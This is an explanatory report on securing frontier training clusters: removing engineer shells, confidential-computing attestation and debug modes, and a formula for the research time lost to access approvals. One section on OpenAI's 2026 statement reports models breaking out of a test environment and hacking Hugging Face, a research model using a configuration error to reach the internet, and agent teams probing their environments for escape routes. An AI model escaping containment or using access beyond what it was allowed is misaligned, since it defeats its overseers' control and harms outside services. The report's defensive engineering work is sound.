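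A laboratory can avoid many of these delays by signing a wide set of diagnostic tools before the run starts. Each tool should accept only fixed options, because a signed copy of gdb that accepted any arguments would restore most of the power of a shell. The set should include tools for examining the weights. For example, when 32 weights suddenly jumped in Meta's two-trillion-parameter model, a program inside an enclave could have reported their positions and sizes without exporting the other weights.

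### How a training run differs from a web service

Google and AWS developed their methods for services, and a training run differs from a service in ways that make some of those methods hard to copy:

| | Web service | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Many servers do the same work, so one can stop | Every rank has to take part |
| Releasing new code | A few servers can try it first | All ranks normally switch together |
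| Size of changes | Usually small | Anything from one setting to a new training method |
| Signs of a bad change | Often errors or slow responses within minutes | Sometimes a slightly worse loss days later |
| Undoing a change | Return to the previous version | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lose the work since |

Google accepts that checking the origin of all code can slow down new projects and experiments with no sensitive data, so it lets some workloads skip the check and keeps them on separate development machines. The main difficulty is that a production training run needs both the freedom of a development machine and the protection of a production one, because it is partly an experiment but holds the laboratory's most sensitive data.

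The SL5 draft moves most experiments out of the enclave, but people still change the code of the main run, and each new version needs a signature. Reviewers can check an improvement while the old version keeps training. If a job has already stopped, though, its GPUs sit idle until the fix is signed, so a laboratory would need a faster review for such fixes.

Separating settings from code would also help. Reviewers could sign a program that accepts any learning rate within a certain range, and researchers could adjust the rate through a logged service without a new signature. The range has to be narrow enough that no value in it could ruin the run.

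Safety checks work as well for training as for services. Suppose an engineer tries to cancel test job 7713 but types 7731, the number of a production run. Requiring a second person's approval to cancel any production run could catch the mistake. Another check could stop people from deleting the last checkpoint that matched its logged hashes. Automatic restarts also work for training, as Meta's Llama 3 run showed. So does Google's practice of granting temporary access and reviewing each use to find out which tool was missing.

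The way engineers handle failures in services carries over only in part to training. A service can lose a server and keep running, so engineers can examine the server later. A training job can do something similar if it has spare nodes and recent checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson describe a newer method in which the surviving nodes recompute only the part of a step that a failed node lost. This makes a failed node easier to replace, but it doesn't help engineers diagnose a hang caused by the code.

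A laboratory can't try new training code on 1% of the ranks of a live run, the way a service can try new code on 1% of its servers. A small test copy of the run is only a partial substitute. If a bad change goes unnoticed for three days on 9,600 GPUs, returning to the checkpoint from before the change discards about 690,000 GPU-hours of work.

Google's 13% estimate doesn't apply to training clusters either. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, so operator mistakes may cause a smaller share of stoppages in training than in services. But one mistake can stop the whole run, and the estimate doesn't account for that.

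### Removing shells in stages

Removing shells from training clusters would go beyond current official guidance. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres still lack established security standards. Their reference design includes interactive shells among its services.

Rami, who helped build the infrastructure security programme at the design software company Figma, argues in *The Path to Zero-Touch Production* that companies can reach zero-touch production in steps. He observes that even at companies with strong security, engineers often end up with routines that require daily work in production. The first step is to find out why they are working there.

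A laboratory could start by sorting a quarter's shell sessions by purpose. Suppose there were 200: 110 to dump stacks, 40 to test nodes, 30 to change settings and 20 for other purposes. Fixed operations for the first three tasks would replace 90% of the sessions. The other 20 could go through a proxy that runs one approved command at a time. To track progress, Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting the people with direct access, the uses of emergency procedures when there is no emergency, and the actions that safety checks block.

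A sensible first step is to remove shells from the cluster that holds the most valuable run and leave them on development machines. Separate groups of machines are harder to keep fully busy, though. When Google moves a machine from one group to another, it has to clear all work from the machine, reboot it and run its most thorough cleaning process. A laboratory that often lends production GPUs to researchers would face similar work each time.

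The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but some parts of the SL5 draft need a much earlier start. Secure buildings take years to plan, and chip makers have to design the security features into the accelerators before manufacturing begins.

Before removing the last shell, the team should deliberately cause several hangs and try to diagnose them without shell access. It also has to decide whether to keep emergency access. Google keeps it for lockouts, but the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding has no emergency exception. A laboratory that follows the draft will sometimes have to restart a run without learning why it stopped.

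## Debugging a run on hardware that hides it from its operators

Even on a cluster without shells, anyone with root on a host can normally read a job's memory. On a rented cluster, that includes some of the provider's staff. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory, so the people who run the server can start and stop a job but can't read its data. The encryption also blocks debugging tools that work from the host, which makes a hung job harder to diagnose.

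### How a protected job gets its keys

A confidential virtual machine gets access to a model's weights in five steps:

1. The host creates the virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host never has. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
2. The processor measures the software as the machine starts, which means that it stores hashes of what it loads. On Intel processors, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, one register covers the firmware and others cover the rest of the boot process.
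3. The processor signs a report containing the hashes and the machine's security settings. Each GPU signs its own report with a key that NVIDIA fused into the chip. A signed report of this kind is an attestation.
4. A verifier, usually a service that the owner of the weights trusts, checks the signatures and compares the reports with its policy.
5. If they match, a key service sends the machine the key that decrypts the model.

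A machine with unapproved software can still start, but without the key it has only encrypted files.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". That is true of a service answering users' questions, but a training job may replace broken nodes for weeks. Each replacement must pass attestation before it joins, because the other ranks will send it gradients and often weights, and a single unverified machine in a 40-node job could expose the model.

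### What debug mode changes

A debug mode lets someone inspect a protected machine, which weakens or removes its confidentiality. The job usually runs as before, so the verifier has to check the attestation to see whether debug mode is on.

| System | What debug mode makes visible | How a verifier can tell | Can it change while a job runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The host can read and change the virtual machine's memory and processor state | A debug bit in the signed report | No, the host sets it when creating the machine |
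| AMD SEV-SNP | The host can have the machine's memory decrypted or changed | A flag in the signed report that permits debugging | No, launch fixes it |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's console output | Every measurement is zero | No, it is a launch option |
| Google Confidential Space | Everything, through a root shell over SSH | The debug status reads `enable` | No, the operator chooses the image at deployment |
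| NVIDIA GPUs | Performance counters and traces, with security protections off | The mode appears in the GPU's report | No, a change needs a reset that wipes the GPU |

On Intel and AMD processors, turning on debug mode doesn't change the software hashes. A machine can load the approved software while the host reads its memory, so a verifier that compares only hashes would release the keys. The key-release policy has to check the debug setting separately. That setting shows only that the host could have read the memory, so the owner should treat anything that entered a debug machine as exposed.

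A Nitro Enclave is a small isolated machine that AWS creates from some of an ordinary virtual machine's processor cores and memory. It has no GPU, so it can't train a large model, but it could run the service that holds the keys. In debug mode, all the measurements in the enclave's attestation become zeros, which makes the mode easy to detect. AWS's *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS* explains how to write a policy that makes decryption depend on the contents of the attestation. The policy will refuse a debug enclave if it requires the real measurements, but may not otherwise. By default, Prowler, a tool that checks cloud settings, searches the previous 90 days of AWS logs for debug enclaves that have requested keys.

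Google's Confidential Space runs a single program on a minimal operating system. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, the production image prevents the operator from accessing the data, while the debug image enables SSH, gives the operator root and keeps the machine running after the program ends. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists `enable` as the value a verifier should look for with the debug image and `disabled-since-boot` as the value for the production image.

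That check is easy to leave out. In an audit, NCC Group (2025) found that a badly written trust policy could let a program on a debug image reach resources on AWS. It recommended requiring the label `STABLE`, which debug images never carry. That requirement could interrupt long runs, because from 1 April 2027 Google will remove the label from an image after about six months. A two-month run that started on a five-month-old image could then start failing attestation halfway through.

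NVIDIA's H100 GPU has three protection modes: off, on and developer tools. When protection is on, the GPU disables its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a job is doing. Developer-tools mode turns the counters back on and disables the security protections so that engineers can use NVIDIA's profiler. The hardware is meant to guard against the host, but the host selects the mode, so the verifier has to check the GPU's report as well as the processor's. The processor's report is still needed because a virtual machine in debug mode would expose any data that passes through its memory, even if the attached GPU were fully protected.

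### A shell inside an attested machine

Attestation covers the software a machine loaded at startup, but not what a person typed later. Suppose an approved image includes an SSH server, and on day 5 a researcher logs in and changes the learning rate. The memory is still encrypted against the host, debug mode is off, and the hashes match. Requesting a new attestation wouldn't reveal the change. Confidential Space fetches a new token every hour, as Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes, but the boot measurements behind it stay the same. Confidential computing can therefore keep out a provider's administrators while leaving the model open to anyone with a login to the virtual machine.

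The simplest solution is an approved image that accepts no logins. If the laboratory wants to allow some, it can make each one leave a mark in the attestation. Intel's TDX has a register called RTMR3 to which software can add measurements while the machine runs. Nobody can overwrite the register directly, because each addition produces

new value = hash(old value, hash of the event).

The login program can add an entry with the user's name and the time before it opens a shell. The verifier can rely on this because the login program is part of the measured image. If someone later deletes a session from the written log, the value recalculated from the log won't match the register.

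The entry doesn't show what the user did, but when the session ends, the login program can add a closing entry with a hash of the session recording. The verifier should treat a session with no closing entry as unrecorded. The shell should run without root because root access can defeat the recorder. The recording may contain training data or weights that the hardware is hiding from the host, so the login program has to encrypt it before it leaves the machine.

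People who build software face a similar problem. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard for documenting software builds, the build platform produces provenance, a signed record of what went into the program. At Build Level 3, the platform may open services that allow remote influence on a build only if the provenance records every such interaction in its external parameters field, which holds inputs from outside the platform.

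The rule concerns software builds, but a laboratory could apply it to training by treating the run as the build and the model as the product. A shell, a notebook and a service that changes the learning rate would then all count as remote influence. A learning-rate change is easy to record because it consists of one value and the step at which it took effect. A shell session is much harder to record, because the record has to include every command, the text of every script and every file the person brought in, not just who logged in and for how long.

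The SLSA rule doesn't address secrecy. A researcher could copy the weights during a fully recorded session without influencing the run, so the laboratory would still need limits on what leaves the machine.

### A hang on day 20

Suppose a confidential run on 40 nodes of eight GPUs hangs on day 20. The company that supplied the training data controls the keys and acts as the verifier. It wants to be able to make two claims: that only approved software could read its data, and that only approved code influenced the model. Nobody can turn on debug mode for machines that are already running, so the engineers have to choose another way to investigate:

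| Choice | What happens to the hung job | Claim about secrecy | Claim about influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart in debug mode with dummy weights and data | The evidence is lost, unless the debug copy runs on other nodes | Still holds, if the debug machines never receive real keys | Still holds, once the real run restarts with a new attestation |
| Export redacted telemetry | The job stays frozen while an approved program collects the evidence | Holds except for the fields that the policy lets out | Still holds |
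| Admit a recorded session | The job stays frozen while an engineer inspects it | Depends on trusting the engineer and the recording | Depends on the recording, unless the run resumes from an earlier checkpoint |

Exporting telemetry is the best first step, because it preserves the hang and burdens the verifier least. The approved image must include the program that collects the telemetry from the start. That program could send function names, line numbers and the state of each collective operation, and leave out variables, error messages and file paths. Google Cloud describes a more basic version for Confidential Space that uses the program's output, exit code and memory use, which helps with a crash, but a hung program has no exit code.

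The exporter should also have a size limit, because whoever writes the training code could hide data in something like a function name. A full set of stacks is 6.4 MB, so copying out 2 TB of weights would take 312,500 exports. But a private record from the training data would fit in one export, so the company that supplied the data should approve the list of fields.

GPU timings are the weakest part of the telemetry. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the usual timing function can return negative values on a protected GPU, and that NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU work. Both restrictions are deliberate. Asad and Grunseid took their timings from a different GPU clock. Tools that run inside the virtual machine and inspect only CPU activity, such as py-spy, should still work if the image allows them. A fault inside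 a collective operation may still need a GPU debugger, so the team should test its debugger on protected GPUs before the run starts.

Engineers also have to keep the GPU driver loaded until they have saved the evidence. NVIDIA (2025) warns that when the driver unloads, it destroys the keys for its secure session with the GPU. A new session requires a reset that wipes the GPU. A setting called persistence mode prevents the driver from unloading.

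Confidential GPUs can also give misleading performance readings. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a GPU running slowly while it appeared 100% busy. One early test seemed to show a 16% slowdown from confidential computing when the true figure was 2%. A node that is slow after a restart is worth rebooting before anyone blames the hardware.

Like a small development copy, a job restarted in debug mode may not reproduce a rare fault. If a hang occurs in a job of this size once every 20 days on average, even a full-size copy that runs for two days has only about a 10% chance of reproducing it (1 − e^(−2/20)), and uses 15,360 GPU-hours. The copy also needs whole nodes. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its protected container system require every GPU on a host to be set up for confidential computing, and a job that uses several GPUs must have all of them in one virtual machine.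 An operator using that system therefore can't set aside one GPU on a production node for ordinary debugging.

A recorded session is possible only if the image that the company approved before day 1 already had a way to log in. Adding one later requires a new image and a restart, which ends the hang. After the session, the team can recover the claim about influence by discarding all 40 virtual machines, starting the approved image again, checking the hash of a checkpoint that the job saved before the login, and resuming from it. If that checkpoint was an hour old when the job hung, the team loses 320 GPU-hours. The session should have had no write access to shared storage, because the engineer could otherwise have left altered code there for the new machines to load.

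A restart doesn't restore the claim about secrecy, because the engineer may have seen training data. If the company can't accept this risk, it should refuse the session and let the job restart without a diagnosis.

### How far confidential training is practical in 2026

Confidential training is practical on a single server in 2026 but largely unproven across many. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same training jobs with and without protection on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs:

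| Model | Normal time per step | Confidential time per step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, because the calculations ran at normal speed. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training. At a 13% slowdown, a 60-day run would take about 68 days.

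NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1% to 7.5% when running a finished model. These figures are a poor guide to training, which needs much more communication between GPUs. NVIDIA reduced the slowdown in the eight-GPU mode of the older H100 and H200 by removing encryption from the links between GPUs.

Runs on several servers face a bigger obstacle because NVIDIA's protected GPUs don't let the network card read their memory directly through RDMA, as it can on an ordinary cluster. The data has to pass through the virtual machine's memory instead, and encrypting it takes about one processor core per GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s on that path in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection.

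The measurements don't cover training across servers, but they allow a rough estimate. The gradients of the 41-billion-parameter model take up 82 GB at two bytes each, or about 10 GB per GPU. To sum them across 40 nodes in a ring, each GPU has to send about 20 GB and receive as much. If one core handles both directions at 10 GB/s, this takes 4 seconds, a quarter of the 15.8-second step. At 3.5 GB/s it takes more than 11 seconds. An ordinary cluster moving 50 GB/s in each direction would need about 0.4 seconds. The job could hide some of the delay by computing while it communicates, but it would also have to encrypt the data again for the network.

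Newer hardware may raise the limit from one server to one rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. A 320-GPU job would still need five racks and a network between them. A standard called TDISP would let a virtual machine bring network cards and GPUs inside its protection, making direct transfers possible again. The hardware and driver support Asad and Grunseid needed to use TDISP wasn't yet available when they ran their tests.

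In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run sensitive jobs on dedicated servers at outside cloud providers, according to the Chinese news site 界面新闻. This could help a laboratory that rents its cluster keep the provider's staff away from the weights.

These products don't yet meet the needs of the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory isolation of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, including the B200, depends on the CPU's protected environment, so a flaw in the CPU could expose the GPU too. They also note that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. A laboratory worried about physical tampering still has to control who enters the building.

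## Estimating what access limits cost in research time

Engineers can measure how much encrypted hardware slows a training job by running the job with and without protection. The effect of limiting human access is harder to measure, because nobody can replay an incident with an open shell to see how it would have gone. An operator can still estimate the most direct loss, which is the time GPUs sit idle while somebody waits for permission.

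### A formula for idle GPUs

The estimate multiplies five numbers:

cost = interruptions × share needing a person × added delay × accelerators × hourly price.

The added delay is only the extra time the limit causes. It excludes the time an engineer would have spent on diagnosis anyway and any wait during which the job keeps running.

Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, the 54 days cost about $42 million, and each hour the whole job is idle costs about $33,000. If the job stops for 30 minutes while an engineer waits for approval, the wait costs about $16,000.

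At Meta, three interruptions needed significant manual intervention. If three need a person here, the job loses 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 hours, which is 0.12% of the run and costs about $49,000. If 10% of the interruptions need a person, the job loses 46.6 × 0.5, or about 23 hours, which is 1.8% of the run and costs about $760,000.

Three is probably too low for a team without Meta's automation. Hangs made up 9.9% of ByteDance's incidents, so 10% is a reasonable figure for a laboratory where a person has to look at every hang. Good diagnostic software would lower that figure.

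Wan and colleagues report that one of ByteDance's jobs, on 9,600 GPUs, spent up to 97% of three months on productive training, so about 3% of the time was lost. On a run like that, losing another 0.12% would hardly be noticeable, but losing another 1.8% would increase the lost time by more than half.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes the assumptions. The last row supposes that interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs.

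| Cases needing a person | Wait | GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | Time lost | Share of the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 minutes | 16,384 | $2 | 1.5 hours | 0.12% | $49,000 |
| 47 (10%) | 30 minutes | 16,384 | $2 | 23 hours | 1.8% | $760,000 |
| 47 (10%) | 5 minutes | 16,384 | $2 | 3.9 hours | 0.3% | $130,000 |
| 47 (10%) | 30 minutes | 16,384 | $4 | 23 hours | 1.8% | $1.5 million |
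| 3 | 8 hours | 16,384 | $2 | 24 hours | 1.9% | $790,000 |
| 284 (10%) | 30 minutes | 100,000 | $2 | 142 hours | 11% | $28 million |

Doubling any one of the five numbers doubles the cost, so the estimate depends most on the number the operator is least sure of. An operator knows how many GPUs a run uses and roughly what they cost. With an approver on duty, the wait might vary between 5 and 30 minutes, a factor of six. The share of interruptions that need a person is the least certain, varying by a factor of about 15 between the two main scenarios. By lowering that share, better automatic diagnosis reduces the cost more than a cheaper GPU contract or a slightly faster approver.

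The exception is a request that nobody answers until morning. Three eight-hour waits take about as much time as 47 half-hour ones. This can be hard to see in an average. If 19 requests take ten minutes each and one takes eight hours, the average is about 34 minutes, but the slow request accounts for 72% of the total waiting time. An operator should look at the longest waits first.

Paying someone to approve requests at night can be worthwhile. At an assumed $100 an hour, round-the-clock cover for 54 days costs about $130,000. If it cuts the wait from 30 minutes to 5, each case saves about $13,700 of GPU time, so the cover pays for itself at the tenth case. With only three cases it would lose money, and approving the on-call engineer in advance would make more sense.

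Larger runs lose more GPU time to waiting because they are interrupted more often and each interruption idles more GPUs. If the failure rate per GPU stays the same, doubling the size of a job quadruples the GPU time lost to waiting. Training methods that let healthy nodes continue when another node fails would weaken this effect.

An operator can also limit the lost time by having software save the stacks, then restarting the job if no approval arrives within, say, 15 minutes. This halves the time lost to a 30-minute wait. If the fault recurs, the estimate should also include the time lost to the second hang.

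### Approvals for restarts and code changes

Approvals for code changes could delay research more than approvals for shells, because people change code much more often than they need to inspect a hung process. ByteDance's 1,000-GPU job had 28 runs in ten days, or 27 restarts. If the GPUs had sat idle for 30 minutes awaiting approval at each restart, the job would have lost 13.5 hours, or 5.6% of the ten days. Some of those restarts followed machine faults and shouldn't need approval.

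Reviewing changes while the old version keeps training avoids most of this loss. Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance's system also applies code changes when a failure forces a restart anyway. The Llama 3 run was interrupted about every 2.8 hours, so a 30-minute review would usually have finished before the next interruption and added no idle time.

Waiting for approval does matter when engineers can solve a failure quickly. ByteDance needs 2 to 15 minutes to locate an explicit failure, so a 30-minute wait for approval would at least triple that time. Automation or a pre-approved operation should handle these cases.

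### What the formula leaves out

**Slower experiments.** The formula counts idle GPUs, but researchers can be idle too. If a researcher can do nothing else while waiting, a 30-minute approval before each eight-hour experiment reduces the number of experiments by about 6%. The same approval before each ten-minute test of a bug fix reduces the number of tests by 75%. A rule that barely slows production runs can therefore greatly slow work on a development machine, which is a good reason not to require approvals for development.

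*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a personal post by someone at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that many people in AI strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research. Researchers would have to wait for approval to run some experiments or use some tools, and for someone to unlock workspaces frozen by false alarms. Some experiments might become impossible because their output could reveal too much about the weights. The post predicts that safety research would suffer at least as much as other work, because much of it involves testing the most capable models in many different ways. These effects are plausible, but the post gives no measurements, and most of its examples involve much stricter security than requiring approval for a shell.

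**Engineering time.** Engineers have to build the approval system, the safe proxy and the recording. If five of them spend six months on this at an assumed $400,000 a year each, the work costs $1 million, or $250,000 a run over four runs. The total is more than the cost of the idle GPUs in the 10% scenario. Small companies have fewer runs to spread the cost over and fewer people to do the work. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, policy director at the evaluation organisation METR, recalls one person saying that meeting strong security requirements might mean taking a whole team of 30 off its research to implement them. This can't be used in the formula because Painter doesn't say how long the work would take, and the remark is one person's expectation about a full set of security measures.

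Security staff also have to give up other work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy, considers the company's outbound bandwidth limits a reasonable use of effort. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he worries that the focus on them and on protecting weights may have drawn attention away from many small, general security improvements.

Researchers who find a rule unreasonable may share an account, keep a session open for days or move work to a machine with weaker controls. Similarly, Karnofsky writes that people who implement safety rules may follow the letter of a rule they think is broadly unreasonable but ignore its purpose. Workarounds also distort the estimate, because the recorded waiting time falls when people find another way in and stop requesting access, even though the risk has risen.

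Access limits may lead some researchers to leave. The Apollo Research employee expects frequent security interruptions to hurt morale, and thinks teams that can share less with each other would lose some of the culture that made the company fast. No laboratory appears to have published figures on how many people left because of access rules. Exit interviews could give a rough idea, although people usually leave for several reasons.

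### Savings to set against the cost

A second person sometimes prevents a mistake. For example, if an engineer cancelled the wrong job, the team would lose an hour of training since the last checkpoint and another hour restarting, or about $66,000 at the prices used above. Preventing one such mistake would save more than the 1.5 hours lost in the three-case scenario. Making up the 23 hours lost in the 10% scenario would require preventing 12 of them.

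No one knows how many mistakes an approval would catch. Google's 13% estimate for outages covers more than approvals, so it can't be used for this. A laboratory can make its own estimate by going through a year of incidents and counting those in which a person's action stopped or damaged a run and an approver would have had enough information to catch the mistake.

Approvals can also reduce the time lost to improvised fixes. An engineer with an open shell may repair a node by hand and tell nobody. When the job moves to another node, the fault returns and a colleague has to diagnose it again. If that takes two hours with the GPUs idle, more time is lost than in all the waiting in the three-case scenario. If the first engineer's request is linked to an incident record, the colleague at least knows where to look. The saving depends on people writing down what they did, which an approval system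 can encourage but can't guarantee.

### What OpenAI's statement covers

The clearest public statement about cost comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards for research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The standards included fewer standing privileges, but they also included much else:

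| Part of the response | What changed | What OpenAI disclosed about its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human and system access | Fewer standing privileges | No separate figure |
| Sandboxing and network isolation | Stronger barriers around code that models write, and around risky work that could reach the internet | Paused workloads and substantial engineering work, with no total |
| Monitoring of models | Detectors and automated investigators that examine what models do | Roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored |

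The delays that OpenAI describes came mostly from pauses. Right after the incident, it stopped its models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads for Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities.

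A two-week pause that left 16,384 GPUs idle would cost about $11 million at $2 per GPU-hour, over 14 times as much as the approvals in the 10% scenario. This isn't an estimate of OpenAI's losses, since it probably used many of its GPUs for other work, but it shows that a pause can easily cost more than approvals plausibly would.

The statement lists the reduction in standing privileges alongside the removal of vulnerable shared services and better security logs, and does not separate its effect on researchers from the effects of the other changes. It is therefore good evidence that rebuilding a research environment quickly takes a lot of research time, but very weak evidence about how much time researchers lose when they have to request a shell.

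The 20% figure doesn't belong in the formula either, because a laboratory would have this monitoring overhead even if nobody logged in to a node. The figure applies to the compute that models use to generate output under monitoring, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. If monitored inference makes up a quarter of a laboratory's compute, the monitoring adds about 5% to the total.

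A second pause, also caused by the effort to contain models, followed in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape from their restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October.

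### Estimates for much stricter security

Published estimates of how much security would slow research mostly concern protection against the most capable states. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to achieve that level of protection within about two years except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. For example, the company might deploy its models only in very limited settings. Karnofsky has inside knowledge, but he gives this as a personal view and doesn't base it on a calculation. He also argues against Anthropic pausing alone, because he thinks other developers wouldn't follow.

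The Apollo Research employee agrees that strict security would slow research a lot, but calls this "a minimal price to pay" for technology that might cause extreme harm. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the delay is worth it when competitors don't accept the same one. Measuring the delay better would help settle only part of this disagreement.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's report about securing weights, proposes postponing the choice. The US government would fund the tools for the highest level of security now, without requiring anyone to use all of them yet. Nevo argues that having this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is reasonable if public money pays for the work and new people do it. If the same few specialists have to leave their current projects, the laboratories lose some research time early.

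In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues similarly aim for a standard that accounts for competitive pressure and the need to keep innovating quickly, and they say new evidence may change its requirements. A laboratory that measured the research time lost to its access rules could therefore influence the standard.

### A trial that would measure the cost

No laboratory appears to have published measurements of how much requiring approval for shell access slows its training runs or its researchers. The closest evidence from the software teams discussed earlier is that the Google security team's use of colleague-approved commands fell by half. That figure covers only one means of access and doesn't show how much time the team gained or lost.

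The easiest first step is to record six timestamps for every incident: when monitoring detected it, when someone requested access, when approval arrived, when the session began, when the engineer found the cause, and when training resumed. The laboratory should also record whether the GPUs were idle and whether other diagnosis continued during the wait. After a few months, it could replace the assumed share and delay in the formula with its own figures. It still couldn't tell from these records whether approval changed how people diagnosed faults, which would require a comparison group.

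In a simple trial, software would randomly assign each incident that needs a person to one of two routes. The engineer would either wait for a colleague's approval or get a recorded session at once, which a colleague would review afterwards. The main result would be the GPU-hours lost between detection and a stable restart. The laboratory should also count harmful changes and faults that return within a week, because a fast repair that fails the next day doesn't save time.

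The trial needs many incidents because repair times vary widely. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)².

This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If repair times have a standard deviation of two hours and the difference is 30 minutes, each group needs 16 × 4² = 256 incidents, or 512 in total. A run with three manual cases would supply far too few. At 47 cases a run, the trial would take 11 runs. A platform with about 60 hangs a day, like ByteDance's, could finish in about nine days if a person had to look at every hang.

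The group without prior approval should work only on jobs whose weights the laboratory could accept losing. On its most valuable runs, the laboratory could compare two acceptable approval methods, such as manual approval and automatic approval for the on-call engineer. Results from cheap jobs may not apply unchanged to expensive ones, because engineers may already be more careful with those.

Slower experiments, workarounds and departures depend on the rules a whole team works under, so randomly assigning incidents can't measure them. A laboratory could instead move teams from standing access to just-in-time access in a random order, one every month. Until the last team moved, the laboratory could compare teams under the two sets of rules. It would track completed experiments per researcher, hours spent waiting, logins that bypassed the broker, and staff turnover. With ten or so teams, it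 could detect a large slowdown but probably not one of a few per cent, and there would be too few resignations within a year to learn much from them.
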